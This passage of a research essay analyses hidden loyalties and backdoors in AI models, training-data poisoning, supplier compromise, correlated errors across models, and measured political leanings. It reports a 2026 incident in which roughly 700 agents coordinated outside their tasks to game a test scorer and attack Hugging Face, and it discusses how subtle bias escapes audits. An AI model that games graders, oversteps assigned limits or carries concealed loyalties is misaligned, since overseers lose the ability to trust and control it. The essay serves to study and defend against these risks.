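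Comparing different models' answers works best when there is a right answer. Honest models often disagree about which bid to accept or how to word a safety rule, so a slight bias in a disloyal model would look like ordinary disagreement. The system that does the checking also has to be trustworthy. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* cites an experiment in which 32 poisoned training examples were enough to put a backdoor into a classifier that screens another model's conversations for harmful content. The classifier otherwise worked nearly as well as before, so testers could miss the change. Kwon and colleagues advise governments to buy from several vendors and to get their evaluation tools from a different source than the systems being evaluated.

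The argument fails if one company pulls far ahead. Banerjee expects this because he thinks AI progress will be faster than exponential, and he sees no easy remedy, since antitrust law is poorly suited to a company that is winning on merit. Weaker models could still test the leading model's programs or check its claims against documents. They would be least useful for judging research or strategy beyond their own ability, which is probably what holders would most want the leading model for.

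Distributing control widely also fails if one actor compromises every leading developer. This might take only one act, rather than several difficult break-ins, if the developers share something, most obviously a base model. Planted behaviours often survive fine-tuning, so they could carry over into each developer's system. Laboratory evidence for this route is good, and many open models share an ancestor, but it is unknown whether any leading closed models do.

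### Text that every developer collects

Developers train on text from the public web, so one person could plant documents that several of them collect. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) measured how many documents a simple backdoor takes. This study, a joint project of the UK AI Security Institute, Anthropic and the Alan Turing Institute, is the source of the 250-document figure that Banerjee and Aarne cite.

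The researchers trained 72 models from scratch, with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, and gave the larger models more text. They mixed in 100, 250 or 500 documents that paired a trigger phrase with gibberish. A hundred documents weren't enough. With 250, models of every size wrote gibberish after the trigger and ordinary text otherwise. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the training text for a 600-million-parameter model and 0.00016% for the largest. Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker needs a fixed share of the text, which would have made large models much harder to poison.

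Planting enough text is therefore unlikely to be the main obstacle. Souly and colleagues cite an estimate that an attacker could alter up to 6.5% of Wikipedia, which would be about 0.27% of Dolma, a widely used training set.

But this is weak evidence that anyone could give several developers' models the same hidden loyalty. The researchers put their documents directly into the training data, whereas an attacker would have to get them past each developer's filters. They did not test whether the backdoor survives the later training that turns a raw model into an assistant, and they say they have not demonstrated a complete attack. In a related experiment, a trigger made a model switch from English to German, but further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect. Their largest model was small by current standards; Thinking Machines Lab's Inkling has over 70 times as many parameters.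 Banerjee and Aarne therefore go beyond the evidence when they suggest that a few documents could poison a model of any size.

The payload was also narrow. Gibberish output helps an actor only if they want to disable rivals' systems at a chosen moment. *How secret loyalty differs from standard backdoor threats* suggests that making a model pursue someone's interests may take significantly more data than making it respond to a trigger.

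Suppose that planted text has a one-in-five chance of taking hold at each of four developers. If the chances are independent, it takes hold at all four only 0.16% of the time. Similar filters and overlapping collections of text would raise that figure, to 20% at most. The actual figure depends on how similar the developers' methods are, which Souly and colleagues did not study. Outside the laboratory, text planted by Pliny the Liberator did alter DeepSeek's R1, but that case involved only one developer's model.

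### Suppliers with several customers

Developers also buy training examples from outside companies. Mercor recruits experts in fields such as medicine and law to help produce training data, and its customers include Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta, according to *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* (Nolan, 2026). *OpenAI、Anthropic背后的AI“数据工厂”，被曝上半年营收41.6亿，超过去年全年* (茄子, 2026) reports that about 91% of Mercor's $614 million revenue in the first half of 2026 came from companies that build foundation models.

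Someone inside a supplier like this could reach the later stages of training without working for any developer. Banerjee and Aarne think it likely that developers vet a supplier's data less carefully than text from the web. Souly and colleagues also found that a small number of poisoned examples can matter at this stage. They fine-tuned Meta's Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on data that taught it to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. For a given number of poisoned examples, the backdoor worked about as well when they were mixed with 100,000 clean examples as with 1,000. They note that attackers could infiltrate the contractors who supply such data, though there has been less research on how practical this is than on how practical it is to poison the web.

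In March 2026, hackers got into Mercor through corrupted versions of LiteLLM, a widely used open-source library. Clubic's *Les secrets les mieux gardés de l’IA menacés après une fuite* reports that those versions were available for only forty minutes. A group that claimed the attack offered about four terabytes of data for sale, and the breach may have exposed the training methods of Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The reports describe theft, not tampering. Mercor makes custom data for each customer, so an intruder who wanted to plant the same loyalty in every customer's models would have had to alter several projects. The breach is good evidence that one intrusion can reach a supplier to four competing developers, but it doesn't show that anyone could use that access to change the developers' models.

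Buying one American and one Chinese model might not avoid a shared supplier. Куликова's *Миллиардеры ИИ-рынка поссорились из-за Mercor* reports that the founders of two other data companies criticised Mercor for selling training data to Chinese customers. Mercor's chief executive denied helping anyone copy OpenAI's and Anthropic's models. The critics compete with Mercor, so their complaint warrants some caution.

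Developers may also share evaluators. *OpenAI, Anthropic, and Meta AI Breaches Shared the Same Testing Vendor* (Ofonagoro, 2026) reports that incidents at the three companies involved the same security-testing vendor. The reported problem was containing AI systems during tests, not hidden loyalties. A dishonest evaluator might be unable to install a hidden loyalty, but it could choose not to report loyalties it found in several companies' models.

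### One government and all its firms

A government can give orders to every developer in its territory without breaking into their systems. China's published rules on AI content already reach developers this way. American practice looks much weaker. *AISN #74*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, a research and advocacy group, reports an executive order in which President Trump asked developers to voluntarily give the government new frontier models 30 days before release so that officials could assess what the models can do. This gives officials early access to several companies' models but no power to change them.

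At least in China, then, the government does have this legal power, but there is no public evidence that any government has used such power to install a hidden loyalty. The best reason to take the possibility seriously is the history of the CIA's secret dealings with encryption companies, which went beyond Crypto AG.

Orders to several companies would be harder to keep secret than ownership of one. At least until AI systems do the technical work, each company would need people to carry out the order, and any of them might reveal it.

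### The problem of using it

Suppose an actor has planted the same loyalty in models that thousands of holders now use. What the actor can do next depends on who runs the models.

When a developer runs a model on its own computers, whoever controls those computers can change it for every customer at once. They could offer an honest model while buyers test it, substitute a disloyal one for a week, and then restore the original. To guard against attackers who swap a model's weights in this way, Banerjee and Aarne recommend that developers sign each version cryptographically and verify its origin at every stage. That should help against an intruder, but an executive with authority over the signatures could probably approve the substitute.

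Nobody can remotely update or recall a copy that a holder has downloaded and runs privately, so the actor cannot correct a mistake, name a new target or cancel the plan. Holders' fine-tuning may also have weakened the loyalty in some copies. The actor cannot safely find out which, because every test on a holder's copy risks exposing the loyalty, and a suspicious holder can examine the file.

However, a downloaded copy doesn't necessarily need a signal from outside. The models in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits* became disloyal when a user showed signs of extreme views that could help a particular politician if the user acted on them. The politician needs no contact with such a model, but users' behaviour, rather than the politician, determines when the model acts on its loyalty.

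Turning many holders' systems at once would probably reveal the hidden loyalty. If 1,000 holders' systems do something harmful on the same day, and each holder independently has a 1% chance of recognising the cause, the chance that nobody does is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000. Exposure might not matter to someone who used that day to seize a government, but an intelligence service that wanted decades of access, as the CIA had through Crypto AG, would lose it.

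A slight, constant bias is much harder for a holder to notice. Imagine that ministries ask a model to choose between equally good bids from two companies. An honest model picks each company half the time, and a disloyal one favours the first by $\delta$. To have an 80% chance of detecting this at the usual 5% significance level, one needs roughly

$$n\approx\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\times 0.25}{\delta^2}\approx\frac{1.96}{\delta^2}$$

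decisions. If the model picks the favoured company 60% of the time, about 200 decisions are enough. At 52%, it takes about 4,900, so a ministry that makes 500 such decisions a year would need almost ten years. Over a million decisions, the favoured company would still gain 20,000 contracts.

Ten ministries that pooled their records could find the same bias in a year, and an evaluator could find it much faster by running thousands of invented bids. This helps explain why sources seem to disagree about how easy bias is to detect. Banerjee and Aarne consider consistent political bias straightforward to detect, while CAIS (2026), a research summary from the Center for AI Safety, describes subtle political bias as "extremely difficult to detect". Yet the centre's researchers detected it by giving models matched requests about left-wing and right-wing topics and comparing the answers. A user who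 sees only one answer can't make that comparison. An evaluator can, but has to know what to compare, which is harder to guess when the bias favours an obscure company than when it favours a political party.

A two-point tilt can make someone rich but is too small to make an army disobey its government. An actor therefore usually has to choose between a large effect that reveals the loyalty and a small one that lasts. Banerjee and Aarne describe a fictional attack on American software that avoids this choice. A compromised coding agent adds subtle flaws to programs, but so rarely that its work looks like ordinary AI-written code. Chinese intelligence then exploits many of the flaws in one coordinated attack. The model's own behaviour never changes suddenly, so monitoring it for sudden changes would not help.

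### After discovery

In that scenario, the developer's researchers discover the problem after nine months. By then the agent has written nearly all new code, and nobody can tell which programs are safe, so companies and the government have to rewrite them from scratch. The scenario is invented and probably close to the worst case, but replacing a disloyal model does not correct the code, reports and decisions it has already produced.

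Replacing the model is easiest when the developer runs it. An honest developer can restore an earlier version for all its customers, including those who never heard about the problem. If the developer planted the loyalty, customers have to move to another company, which helps only if that company's model lacks it. Holders who run their own copies have to learn of the danger, work out whether their model descends from the compromised one, and replace it themselves. Some will be slow, as the lasting popularity of old Llama models suggests.

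Repairing a model is less reliable than replacing it, because ordinary fine-tuning can leave a backdoor partly intact. *A Research Agenda for Secret Loyalties* lists removing a backdoor without knowing its trigger as an open research problem.

Banerjee points out that if investigators trace a hidden loyalty to the person who planted it, companies can lock that person out, and a retrained model is then much less likely to have the same problem. A bad goal that arose by accident, however, might reappear in the next training run. He accepts that locking out the culprit works less well against states, which are hard to expel from a network or prosecute.

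Tracing a loyalty could be difficult. Crypto's engineers found weaknesses without learning who had ordered them. Forethought's *ML research directions for preventing catastrophic data poisoning* raises the possibility that defenders can win only if companies record all their training data, in which case companies would have to build the recording systems well before an attack. Banerjee and Aarne also want the American government to set up a centre where leading developers and security agencies can share warnings. That would help developers protect their customers, but a hospital with a private copy would still need someone to pass the warning on.

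The Mercor breach suggests that even well-informed companies may react differently to the same warning. Meta suspended its work with Mercor. The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026) reports investigations at OpenAI and Anthropic, but OpenAI continued its projects with Mercor in the meantime, according to Clubic.

### When the owner's own AI turns

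Hidden loyalties also threaten people who want to concentrate power. A ruler who replaces officials and soldiers with AI systems has fewer people to fear, but depends on systems that somebody else may have corrupted. The Center for AI Safety argues that this danger could restrain such people, an effect it calls "deterrence by betrayal".

It first argues that many actors might want to sabotage AI systems. A hostile state might want an enemy's autonomous weapons to attack their own side. A developer might secretly instruct its models to betray the government during operations that the developer opposes, and an engineer who lost a job to AI might want revenge. The centre also thinks that attacks may take few resources and that no defence is reliable. A leader who believed this would hesitate to give AI control of anything important, and developers would hesitate to let AI do their research for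 fear that the resulting models would be disloyal.

If the argument is right, shared origins help a would-be dictator less than they first appear to. Someone who plants a hidden loyalty in a widely used model cannot be sure that no one else has done the same, and others have more to gain from corrupting the model as more power comes to depend on it.

However, the claim that attacks take few resources is stronger than the evidence supports. The centre relies partly on poisoned public data, but Souly and colleagues planted only simple behaviours, and their models had not been through realistic later training.

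"Deterrence" may also be the wrong word. *Refining MAIM*, from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, sets out two requirements for deterrence, a clearly communicated red line and a credible threat to punish anyone who crosses it. It applies this test to an earlier proposal from the Center for AI Safety, under which states would threaten to attack each other's most aggressive AI projects. Betrayal fits the test badly because a saboteur who reveals which model is corrupt gives its owner the chance to replace it, while an owner who faces unknown saboteurs doesn't know what behaviour would satisfy them. The risk might still make a cautious leader more careful, but it would do little to stop one who felt sure of the system or was desperate enough to gamble.

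Relying on betrayal could also make AI more dangerous. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) warns that states might deter their adversaries by turning leading AI systems against them, and so against many people. It concedes that states would train AI to favour their own interests anyway, so the additional danger is unclear.

The threat also applies to less powerful holders, such as hospitals and small states, which have fewer experts than a large government to look for a corrupted model. If fear of such a model drives these holders to the few suppliers that can afford thorough checks, even more of them could come to depend on the same models.

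## Do models from different developers make the same mistakes?

Holders may converge on the same few suppliers because they fear corrupted models, but also simply because they all want the most accurate model. Kleinberg and Raghavan (2021), in *Algorithmic Monoculture and Social Welfare*, showed that choosing the same model can leave a group worse off even if nothing is wrong with that model. Holders who deliberately pick models from different developers may also get less variety than they expect, because separately trained models often make the same mistakes.

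### When the better tool gives worse results

Kleinberg and Raghavan imagine two firms that each want to hire one person from the same pool of candidates. Each firm can rank the candidates itself, or it can use an algorithm's ranking, which is more accurate but identical for both firms. The firms hire in random order, and each takes its highest-ranked candidate still available.

In a small example, three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to either firm. The example follows one of Kleinberg and Raghavan's models, in which a ranking becomes less likely by a constant factor for each pair of candidates it puts in the wrong order. If the factor is 2 for a firm's own ranking and 2.15 for the algorithm's, the firm puts the best candidate first 57.1% of the time and the algorithm 59.5%. The table gives the average value of the person a firm hires.

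| | Rival ranks for itself | Rival uses the algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Firm ranks for itself | 2.241 | 2.230 |
| Firm uses the algorithm | 2.272 | 2.233 |

A firm gains by using the algorithm whatever its rival does. But when both use it, each gets 2.233, less than the 2.241 they would each get if neither did. The second firm may notice a good candidate the first one underrated if it makes its own ranking, but a shared ranking leads both to underrate the same person. The best candidate goes unhired 12.9% of the time when both firms use the algorithm, compared with 11.6% when they judge for themselves.

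The loss here is under half a percent. Kleinberg and Raghavan describe a case where it is about 4%, and they construct others where it is large enough to turn an overall gain into a loss. In some of their other models, sharing a ranking makes no difference or helps, and an algorithm that is much more accurate than the firms benefits everyone. *Price of Anarchy of Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026), which calculates the largest possible loss in a similar hiring market, concludes that monoculture doesn't seem to pose a grave risk to overall welfare in that market.

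For widely distributed control, the incentive to choose the same model is more worrying than the size of the loss. Each holder has a reason to choose the best available model, and nobody is rewarded for choosing a slightly worse one that makes different mistakes. So a market can lose its variety even if all the holders would be better off keeping it.

### Twenty-seven versions of one program

In N-version programming, engineers seek variety by having several people write the same program separately. A computer runs all the versions and uses the majority output. This works well if the versions fail independently. Knight and Leveson (1986) tested that assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming*, using 27 versions that programmers wrote independently from one specification.

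Ganssle, who edits a newsletter on embedded software, recounts that each version went through a million automated tests and that many versions failed in the same way on the same inputs. Knight and Leveson rejected the hypothesis that the versions failed independently, at the 99% confidence level. Brilliant, Knight and Leveson (1990) later stressed in *Analysis of faults in an N-version software experiment* that each version was extremely reliable by itself, but several failed together much too often.

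Programmers who never speak to each other can still fail together if some inputs are harder than others. Suppose 1% of inputs are hard, each program fails on a fifth of those, and no program ever fails on the rest. Each program then fails on 0.2% of all inputs. If the failures were independent, at least two of three programs would fail together on about 0.0012% of inputs. But they all struggle with the same hard inputs, and on those the chance that at least two fail is

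$$3\times0.2^2\times0.8+0.2^3=0.104,$$

which is about 0.1% of all inputs. Voting halves the failure rate, whereas independence would have cut it more than a hundredfold. University of Washington course slides make a similar point, that several versions may bring an additive benefit but not a multiplicative one.

In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered supporters of N-version programming by saying they had tested only whether versions fail independently. Their result means that one can't multiply the failure rates of two systems to find out how often both will fail, though a second version may still be useful. Checking independence directly may be impossible for very reliable systems, because joint failures would be too rare to count. For this reason, Butler and Finelli argued in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical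 Software Reliability* that experiments can't justify assuming independence in software that lives depend on.

Cost used to limit N-version programming mostly to safety-critical systems. According to Shape of Code's *Reliability via N-version programming* (2026), people have started experimenting with it again because language models make extra versions cheap. But if one model writes every version, the versions all have the same author, unlike Knight and Leveson's.

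### Two wrong models, one wrong answer

Language models fail far more often than Knight and Leveson's programs did, so researchers have plenty of joint failures to study. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compares the answers of over 350 models, mostly using data from two public leaderboards of multiple-choice questions, Hugging Face's and Stanford's HELM. Accurate models often agree because they are both right, so the researchers took only the questions that both models in a pair got wrong and measured how often the two chose the same wrong answer.

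When two models both answered a HELM question incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Each question had three wrong options, so random choices among them would have matched a third of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions had ten options, the average was 42%, compared with 13% by chance.

Shared origins partly explain why models make the same mistakes. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, two models of average accuracy with different developers and architectures (network designs) gave the same wrong answer to about 40% of the questions they both got wrong. This share was almost 7 percentage points higher if the models had the same developer and nearly 8 points higher if they had the same architecture. Architecture is only a rough measure of ancestry. Models derived from the same base model normally share its architecture, but so do many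 models that companies train separately.

More accurate models also agreed more on their mistakes. On HELM, agreement was about 13 points higher when both models were one standard deviation more accurate than average, while a shared developer added only 2 points. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, the same increase in accuracy added 5 points, less than a shared developer did. On both leaderboards, unrelated models agreed on their mistakes far more often than would be expected by chance.

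On HELM, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave different answers on only about four of the roughly 3,100 questions that both got wrong. They matched more closely than two Llama models, one of which was based on the other. Kim and colleagues knew of no publicly stated relationship between Google's model and Writer's. The match doesn't prove that one exists, but a buyer who chose these two models for variety would have got almost none.

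### Agreement beyond what accuracy explains

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity differently. They took the agreement between two models, subtracted what one would expect from two independent models of the same accuracy, and divided by the largest possible excess:

$$\kappa=\frac{c_{\text{obs}}-c_{\text{exp}}}{1-c_{\text{exp}}}.$$

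Here $c_{\text{obs}}$ is the observed agreement and $c_{\text{exp}}$ the expected agreement. If the models have accuracies $a_1$ and $a_2$ and every question has $m$ options, then

$$c_{\text{exp}}=a_1a_2+\frac{(1-a_1)(1-a_2)}{m-1}.$$

The first term is the chance that both are right, and the second is the chance that both pick the same wrong option. Suppose two models agree on 80% of four-option questions. If each is right half the time, the expected agreement is 33% and $\kappa$ is 0.70. If each is right 80% of the time, the expected agreement is 65% and $\kappa$ is 0.42, because accurate models would agree on most questions anyway. The full measure also uses the probability that each model gives to every option, so two models that split their probability between the same two answers count as similar even if they choose different ones.

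Goel and colleagues sorted 130 models into five groups by accuracy and compared each model with those in its group that came from other developers. Similarity rose strongly with accuracy on both sets of questions. The trend was stronger among models trained to follow instructions, the kind most holders use.

The same measure predicted how generously models marked each other's work. Nine models judged, without an answer key, whether other models' free-text answers were correct. All nine gave higher marks to models more similar to themselves, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, one Qwen judge marked a small Qwen model 71% correct and a large Llama model 67%, although the Qwen model had scored 41% on multiple-choice versions of the questions and the Llama model 51%. Kim and colleagues also found in their own data that a judge that shares a model's mistake marks the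 wrong answer as right, which makes weaker models look better than they are.

This is a problem for Banerjee's proposal that different companies' models check one another, because a model is least likely to detect a bad answer that it would have given itself. Banerjee meant the checks to catch hidden loyalties, and a model without one should still flag another's disloyal answer, but only if it detects it.

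### How much of the agreement is real?

The chance baselines are too low, because some wrong answers are more tempting than others. If a question's three wrong options attract 60%, 30% and 10% of wrong answers, two independent models will agree on

$$0.6^2+0.3^2+0.1^2=0.46$$

of their shared mistakes. That would account for almost half the gap between the 33% baseline and the 60% on HELM. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that accurate models may prefer wrong answers that are closer to the right one, which could also explain some of the rise with accuracy.

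Flawed questions could have a similar effect. Suppose the answer key is wrong on 3% of questions and every good model answers those questions correctly. They would make up 7.5% of the apparent errors of a model that the key marks wrong on 40% of questions, and 30% for a model marked wrong on 10%. Agreement on "errors" would then rise with accuracy, even though the models answered the flawed questions correctly. Neither study's measure can distinguish a flawed question from a real shared mistake.

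Goel and colleagues tested whether harder questions explained the trend, and found that models were only slightly more similar on them. Their comparison across developers also excludes the most obvious cases of shared ancestry, but it can't exclude all of them, since two companies may have trained on the outputs of the same third model.

Both studies also used models that are now old. The newest ones in Kim and colleagues' hiring simulation include Claude Sonnet from October 2024 and GPT-4o mini. Kohli's 2026 measurement found an average correlation of 0.39 across seven model families, which suggests that substantial overlap remains. But a measurement from one point in time can't show whether models are still becoming more alike.

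### A hundred models that count as five

Kohli's effective number of independent systems comes from asking how much an average improves as one adds more judgements to it. Suppose $n$ models each estimate some quantity with the same variance $\sigma^2$, and any two models' errors have correlation $r$. The variance of their average is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\bigl(1+(n-1)r\bigr).$$

The average of $m$ independent estimates has variance $\sigma^2/m$. Setting the two equal gives Kohli's formula:

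$$m=\frac{n}{1+(n-1)r}.$$

At a correlation of $r = 0.2$ between their errors, a hundred models count as $100/20.8$, or about 4.8, independent models. Adding more models never raises this number above $1/r$, which is 5.

| Correlation | 5 models | 100 models | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 100 | none |
| 0.05 | 4.2 | 16.8 | 20 |
| 0.2 | 2.8 | 4.8 | 5 |
| 0.39 | 2.0 | 2.5 | 2.6 |

If a buyer has five models with a correlation of 0.2, adding 95 more with the same correlation would raise the number of effective judgements from 2.8 to 4.8. Replacing the original five with five models whose correlation was 0.05 would raise it to 4.2. A buyer who wants protection from shared mistakes is therefore usually better off with a few dissimilar models than with many similar ones.

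Using the 60% from HELM as $r$ in this formula would be a mistake, because that figure measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas $r$ also depends on how often they are wrong together.

The formula describes averages, and majority votes can do worse than it suggests. Suppose each of a hundred models is wrong 10% of the time. On a fifth of questions they all give the same answer, and on the rest they err independently, so the correlation between any two models' errors is 0.2. The majority is almost never wrong on the questions where the models err independently. But it is wrong on 10% of the questions where they all answer alike, which is 2% of all questions. Adding another thousand such models would not lower that rate, while a majority of five independent models would be wrong on only 0.9% of questions.

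### Applicants whom every model rejects

Kim and colleagues also simulated a job market to see how shared errors affect applicants. Twenty models scored 60 résumés against 30 job descriptions, and each simulated firm interviewed its top quarter of applicants. If every firm uses the same model for the same job, three quarters of applicants get no interviews. If twenty firms each choose at random instead, only about 0.3% (0.75²⁰) get none.

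When the firms used twenty different models, about 20% of applicants still got no interview. Five or six firms deciding independently would have excluded about the same share. Some of those applicants were probably unsuitable for the job, so rejecting them wasn't a shared mistake. But an applicant whom the first model wrongly rejects gets far fewer second chances than the number of firms suggests.

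The firms hired the most suitable people when each used a recent model from a different developer. Those models were more alike than a random selection, but their greater accuracy made up for this. The firms did worst when they all used one randomly chosen model. But applicants who got jobs ended up at firms they liked better when all the firms used the same model, because a favoured applicant received many offers and could choose among them.

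A state choosing among AI systems faces a similar trade-off between accuracy and variety. If more accurate models are also more alike, a state that insists on variety may have to accept more mistakes in ordinary times in return for fewer shared ones.

### Seven hundred copies and one attack

Exam answers are weak evidence of whether many copies of a model would all take the same harmful action. An incident in July 2026 provides more direct evidence. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, examined how AI agents taking an OpenAI cybersecurity test came to attack Hugging Face.

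The agents were meant to work in isolation, but about 1,200 of them found a way to communicate and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Many had impossible tasks and were looking for ways to cheat the test's automatic scorer. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the scorer worked. About 700 agents joined it. Among 533 agents that had been in contact with the others for at least four hours before the attack began, over 90% quickly took part, although METR thinks some may have done so only briefly.

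In their written reasoning, the agents acknowledged that the attack was outside their assignments. They joined anyway because they expected it to help the group and were inclined to help their peers. Some risked failing their own tasks to get information for the others. At least one agent judged the activity malicious and decided not to participate, according to a passage quoted by a commenter under *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong.

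The agents' 700 decisions were not independent, because the agents were in contact, assigned each other work and could see that others had already joined. The effective-number formula therefore doesn't apply. About 95% of the agents were copies of one unreleased research model, and most or all of the rest were copies of GPT-5.6 Sol, also from OpenAI, so the incident is no evidence of how another developer's models would have behaved. One researcher told METR that OpenAI had trained the agents to collaborate in certain cases, which may have contributed. Shivam's *How OpenAI's AI agents found a way to coordinate* cites OpenAI's finding that agents had already started leaving notes for one another during training in May. METR's account also has weaknesses, since its staff relied heavily on AI agents to read the enormous records and found that their work was often unreliable.

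Even so, the incident shows that a disposition shared by many copies can lead to joint action that no human planned. OpenAI ran all these agents and could investigate them together. If the copies had belonged to 700 different holders and had found a way to communicate, each holder would have seen only one agent misbehaving.

### Which kinds of agreement matter in a contest for power

Most agreement between models is harmless, as when every holder's model answers a chemistry question correctly. Models can also appear to fail together when they are right, because the test's answer key is wrong. If the models are all wrong but give different answers, holders have some protection, because they can see the disagreement and look more closely.

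Identical mistakes remove that warning, and someone who can predict them can exploit them. Suppose one company's model writes software for ministries and leaves a security hole in 5% of programs, and another company's model reviews the code. If the reviewer misses 10% of the holes, 0.5% of programs go into use with one. If it tends to overlook many of the same holes as the first model and misses 60%, 3% of programs do. An attacker who learned which holes both models overlook could search for them in every ministry that used the models, without having planted anything.

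Mistakes that consistently favour one side could also affect a contest for power, even if nobody intended them. A political leaning shared by several developers' models might have this effect.

In a coup, the similarity that matters most is in how models respond to unlawful orders. Giving each ministry its own supplier would not provide a check if all the models would comply. If they would all refuse, their similarity would be protective, and the danger would come from a model that behaved differently. Researchers can't tell which is more likely from multiple-choice exams or résumé scores, but they could learn more by giving many developers' models the same unlawful orders in realistic simulations and recording which ones refuse.

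## Do commercial models share the same political leanings?

On American political questions, most leading models lean left, including some that their makers market to conservatives. The size of the lean varies between models and depends a good deal on the method used to measure it. Researchers give models political questionnaires, ask people to rate the models' answers, or compare the models' replies to matched requests about opposing sides.

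### Making a model choose

The earliest studies used questionnaires written for people, such as the Political Compass, which scores economic and social views separately. *Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (Phan, Kim and colleagues, 2026) reports that in 2024 Rozado gave such tests to 24 models and found consistently left-of-centre answers. *The Hidden Bias* (2025) also scored every model it tested as economically left and socially libertarian.

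Phan and colleagues, most of whom work at the Center for AI Safety, showed models pairs of American policy proposals, drawn from 136 in 18 areas, and asked which one they would prefer the government to carry out. They used the answers to estimate how strongly each model favoured each proposal. They used simulated choices for 38 politicians and party platforms as a comparison, and found that one axis accounted for 77% of the variation among them. Bernie Sanders is at −11.4 on that axis, Joe Biden at −9.4 and Donald Trump at +9.7.

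GPT-5.5 scored −8.0, Claude Opus 4.7 scored −5.0 and Grok 4.3 scored +3.0. Qwen3-14B, a small open model from Alibaba, scored −8.1, almost the same as GPT-5.5. The scale is approximate because another language model, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B, supplied the politicians' choices. The researchers left out Gemini 3.1 Pro because it refused too many questions.

Critics of forced-choice questions object that the answers change with the wording and may not predict how a model behaves in ordinary use. Törnberg and Schimmel (2026), in *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor*, gave three questionnaires to six frontier models and varied only the asker's stated identity. Across 30,990 responses, the models adapted their answers to that identity. A standard test may therefore partly measure how a model tailors its answers to what a researcher would likely want to hear.

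Macmillan-Scott, Jacobs and colleagues (2026), in *Framing the Narrative*, collected multiple-choice and free-text answers from ten models on topics in the United States, Britain and Australia. They swapped contested terms that signal a side, such as "undocumented" and "illegal" for immigrants. This reversed the side a model took in 16.9% of matched pairs for open-weight models and 4.2% for closed ones. Most answers therefore stayed on the same side, especially in the closed models that most people use.

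Questionnaires can also make a weak model look moderate. In *Large Means Left*, Exler, Schutera and colleagues (2025) used the Wahl-O-Mat, a German guide that matches voters to parties, and found that larger models leaned further left. But a model that answered at random would land near the centre, and *Navigating the digital spectrum* (2026) suggests that the smallest models' central scores often reflect a weak grasp of the questions. Larger models may score further left simply because they answer more consistently.

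### Asking people to judge

To study the kind of answer that users see, Andrew Hall, Sean Westwood and Justin Grimmer put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies and had more than 10,000 Americans rate the replies. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) reports that both Republicans and Democrats saw nearly all the models' answers to 18 of the questions as left-leaning. They perceived four times as much slant in OpenAI's models as in Google's. Google's and DeepSeek's models were statistically indistinguishable from neutral on average, and models from Elon Musk's xAI had the second-strongest left lean.

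Democrats also saw a left lean in the models of seven of the eight companies, so conservative suspicion can't fully explain the perceived slant. Hall acknowledges, however, that people can mistake an uncomfortable fact for a slant.

The Washington Post adapted this method for newer models in June 2026. According to Világgazdaság's *Nagy chatbot-teszt* (2026), its journalists asked more than two dozen questions, requested 30-word answers, and sorted them by which side's arguments they contained. Business Today's *Are AI chatbots politically biased?* reports that GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers, both sides in 17%, and only right-leaning arguments in 3%. Gemini 3.1 Pro presented both sides in 93% of answers. Grok 4.3 gave only left-leaning arguments in 40% and only right-leaning ones in 33%.

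The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* reports that DeepSeek V4 Pro gave only left-leaning arguments 70% of the time. The gap between it and GPT-5.5 is about three answers, since GPT-5.5's 3% was a single answer. Limiting answers to 30 words also leaves little room for a second point of view, though Gemini usually included one.

### Swapping the sides

A model can favour one side without stating an opinion, for example by writing a better essay for it. Anthropic's *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025) tested models with 1,350 pairs of requests on 150 topics, such as one from a Democratic and one from a Republican perspective on healthcare. Anthropic's own Claude Sonnet 4.5 graded whether each model had helped both sides equally well. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Meta's Llama 4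 66%.

Anthropic has an interest in the result, though two competitors scored slightly higher than Claude. When Anthropic repeated the grading with GPT-5, the two graders agreed on 92% of individual pairs. They differed most on Llama 4, and Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* explains that GPT-5 sometimes passed replies that sounded helpful but didn't do what the user asked.

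Phan and colleagues looked for subtler differences. They matched 50 pairs of subjects, such as socialism with capitalism and Barack Obama with Ronald Reagan. They asked models to describe each subject as good, bad, right and wrong, with five wordings of each request, for a total of 1,000 paired queries. GPT-5.5 judged each pair of replies, checking for 38 techniques, such as attaching caveats to only one side. When the researchers asked GPT-5.5 itself to criticise Christianity, it gave a long list of harms. When they asked it to criticise Islam, it declined to make a "blanket attack" and offered to discuss particular doctrines or movements.

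OpenAI tests its models on about 500 prompts, covering 100 topics from five political perspectives each. Its *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) reported that GPT-5's bias scores were about 30% lower than those of its earlier models and that strongly worded liberal prompts made models least objective. It also estimated that under 0.01% of ChatGPT's replies showed signs of political bias, which could still mean up to 100,000 in every billion. Most conversations aren't about politics, so this figure shows little about how ChatGPT handles political ones.

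### American, Chinese and European models compared

The table combines the Washington Post's results with Phan and colleagues' results for models they tested in 2026. A higher tone score means a model wrote about both sides more similarly. A negative policy score is on the Democratic side.

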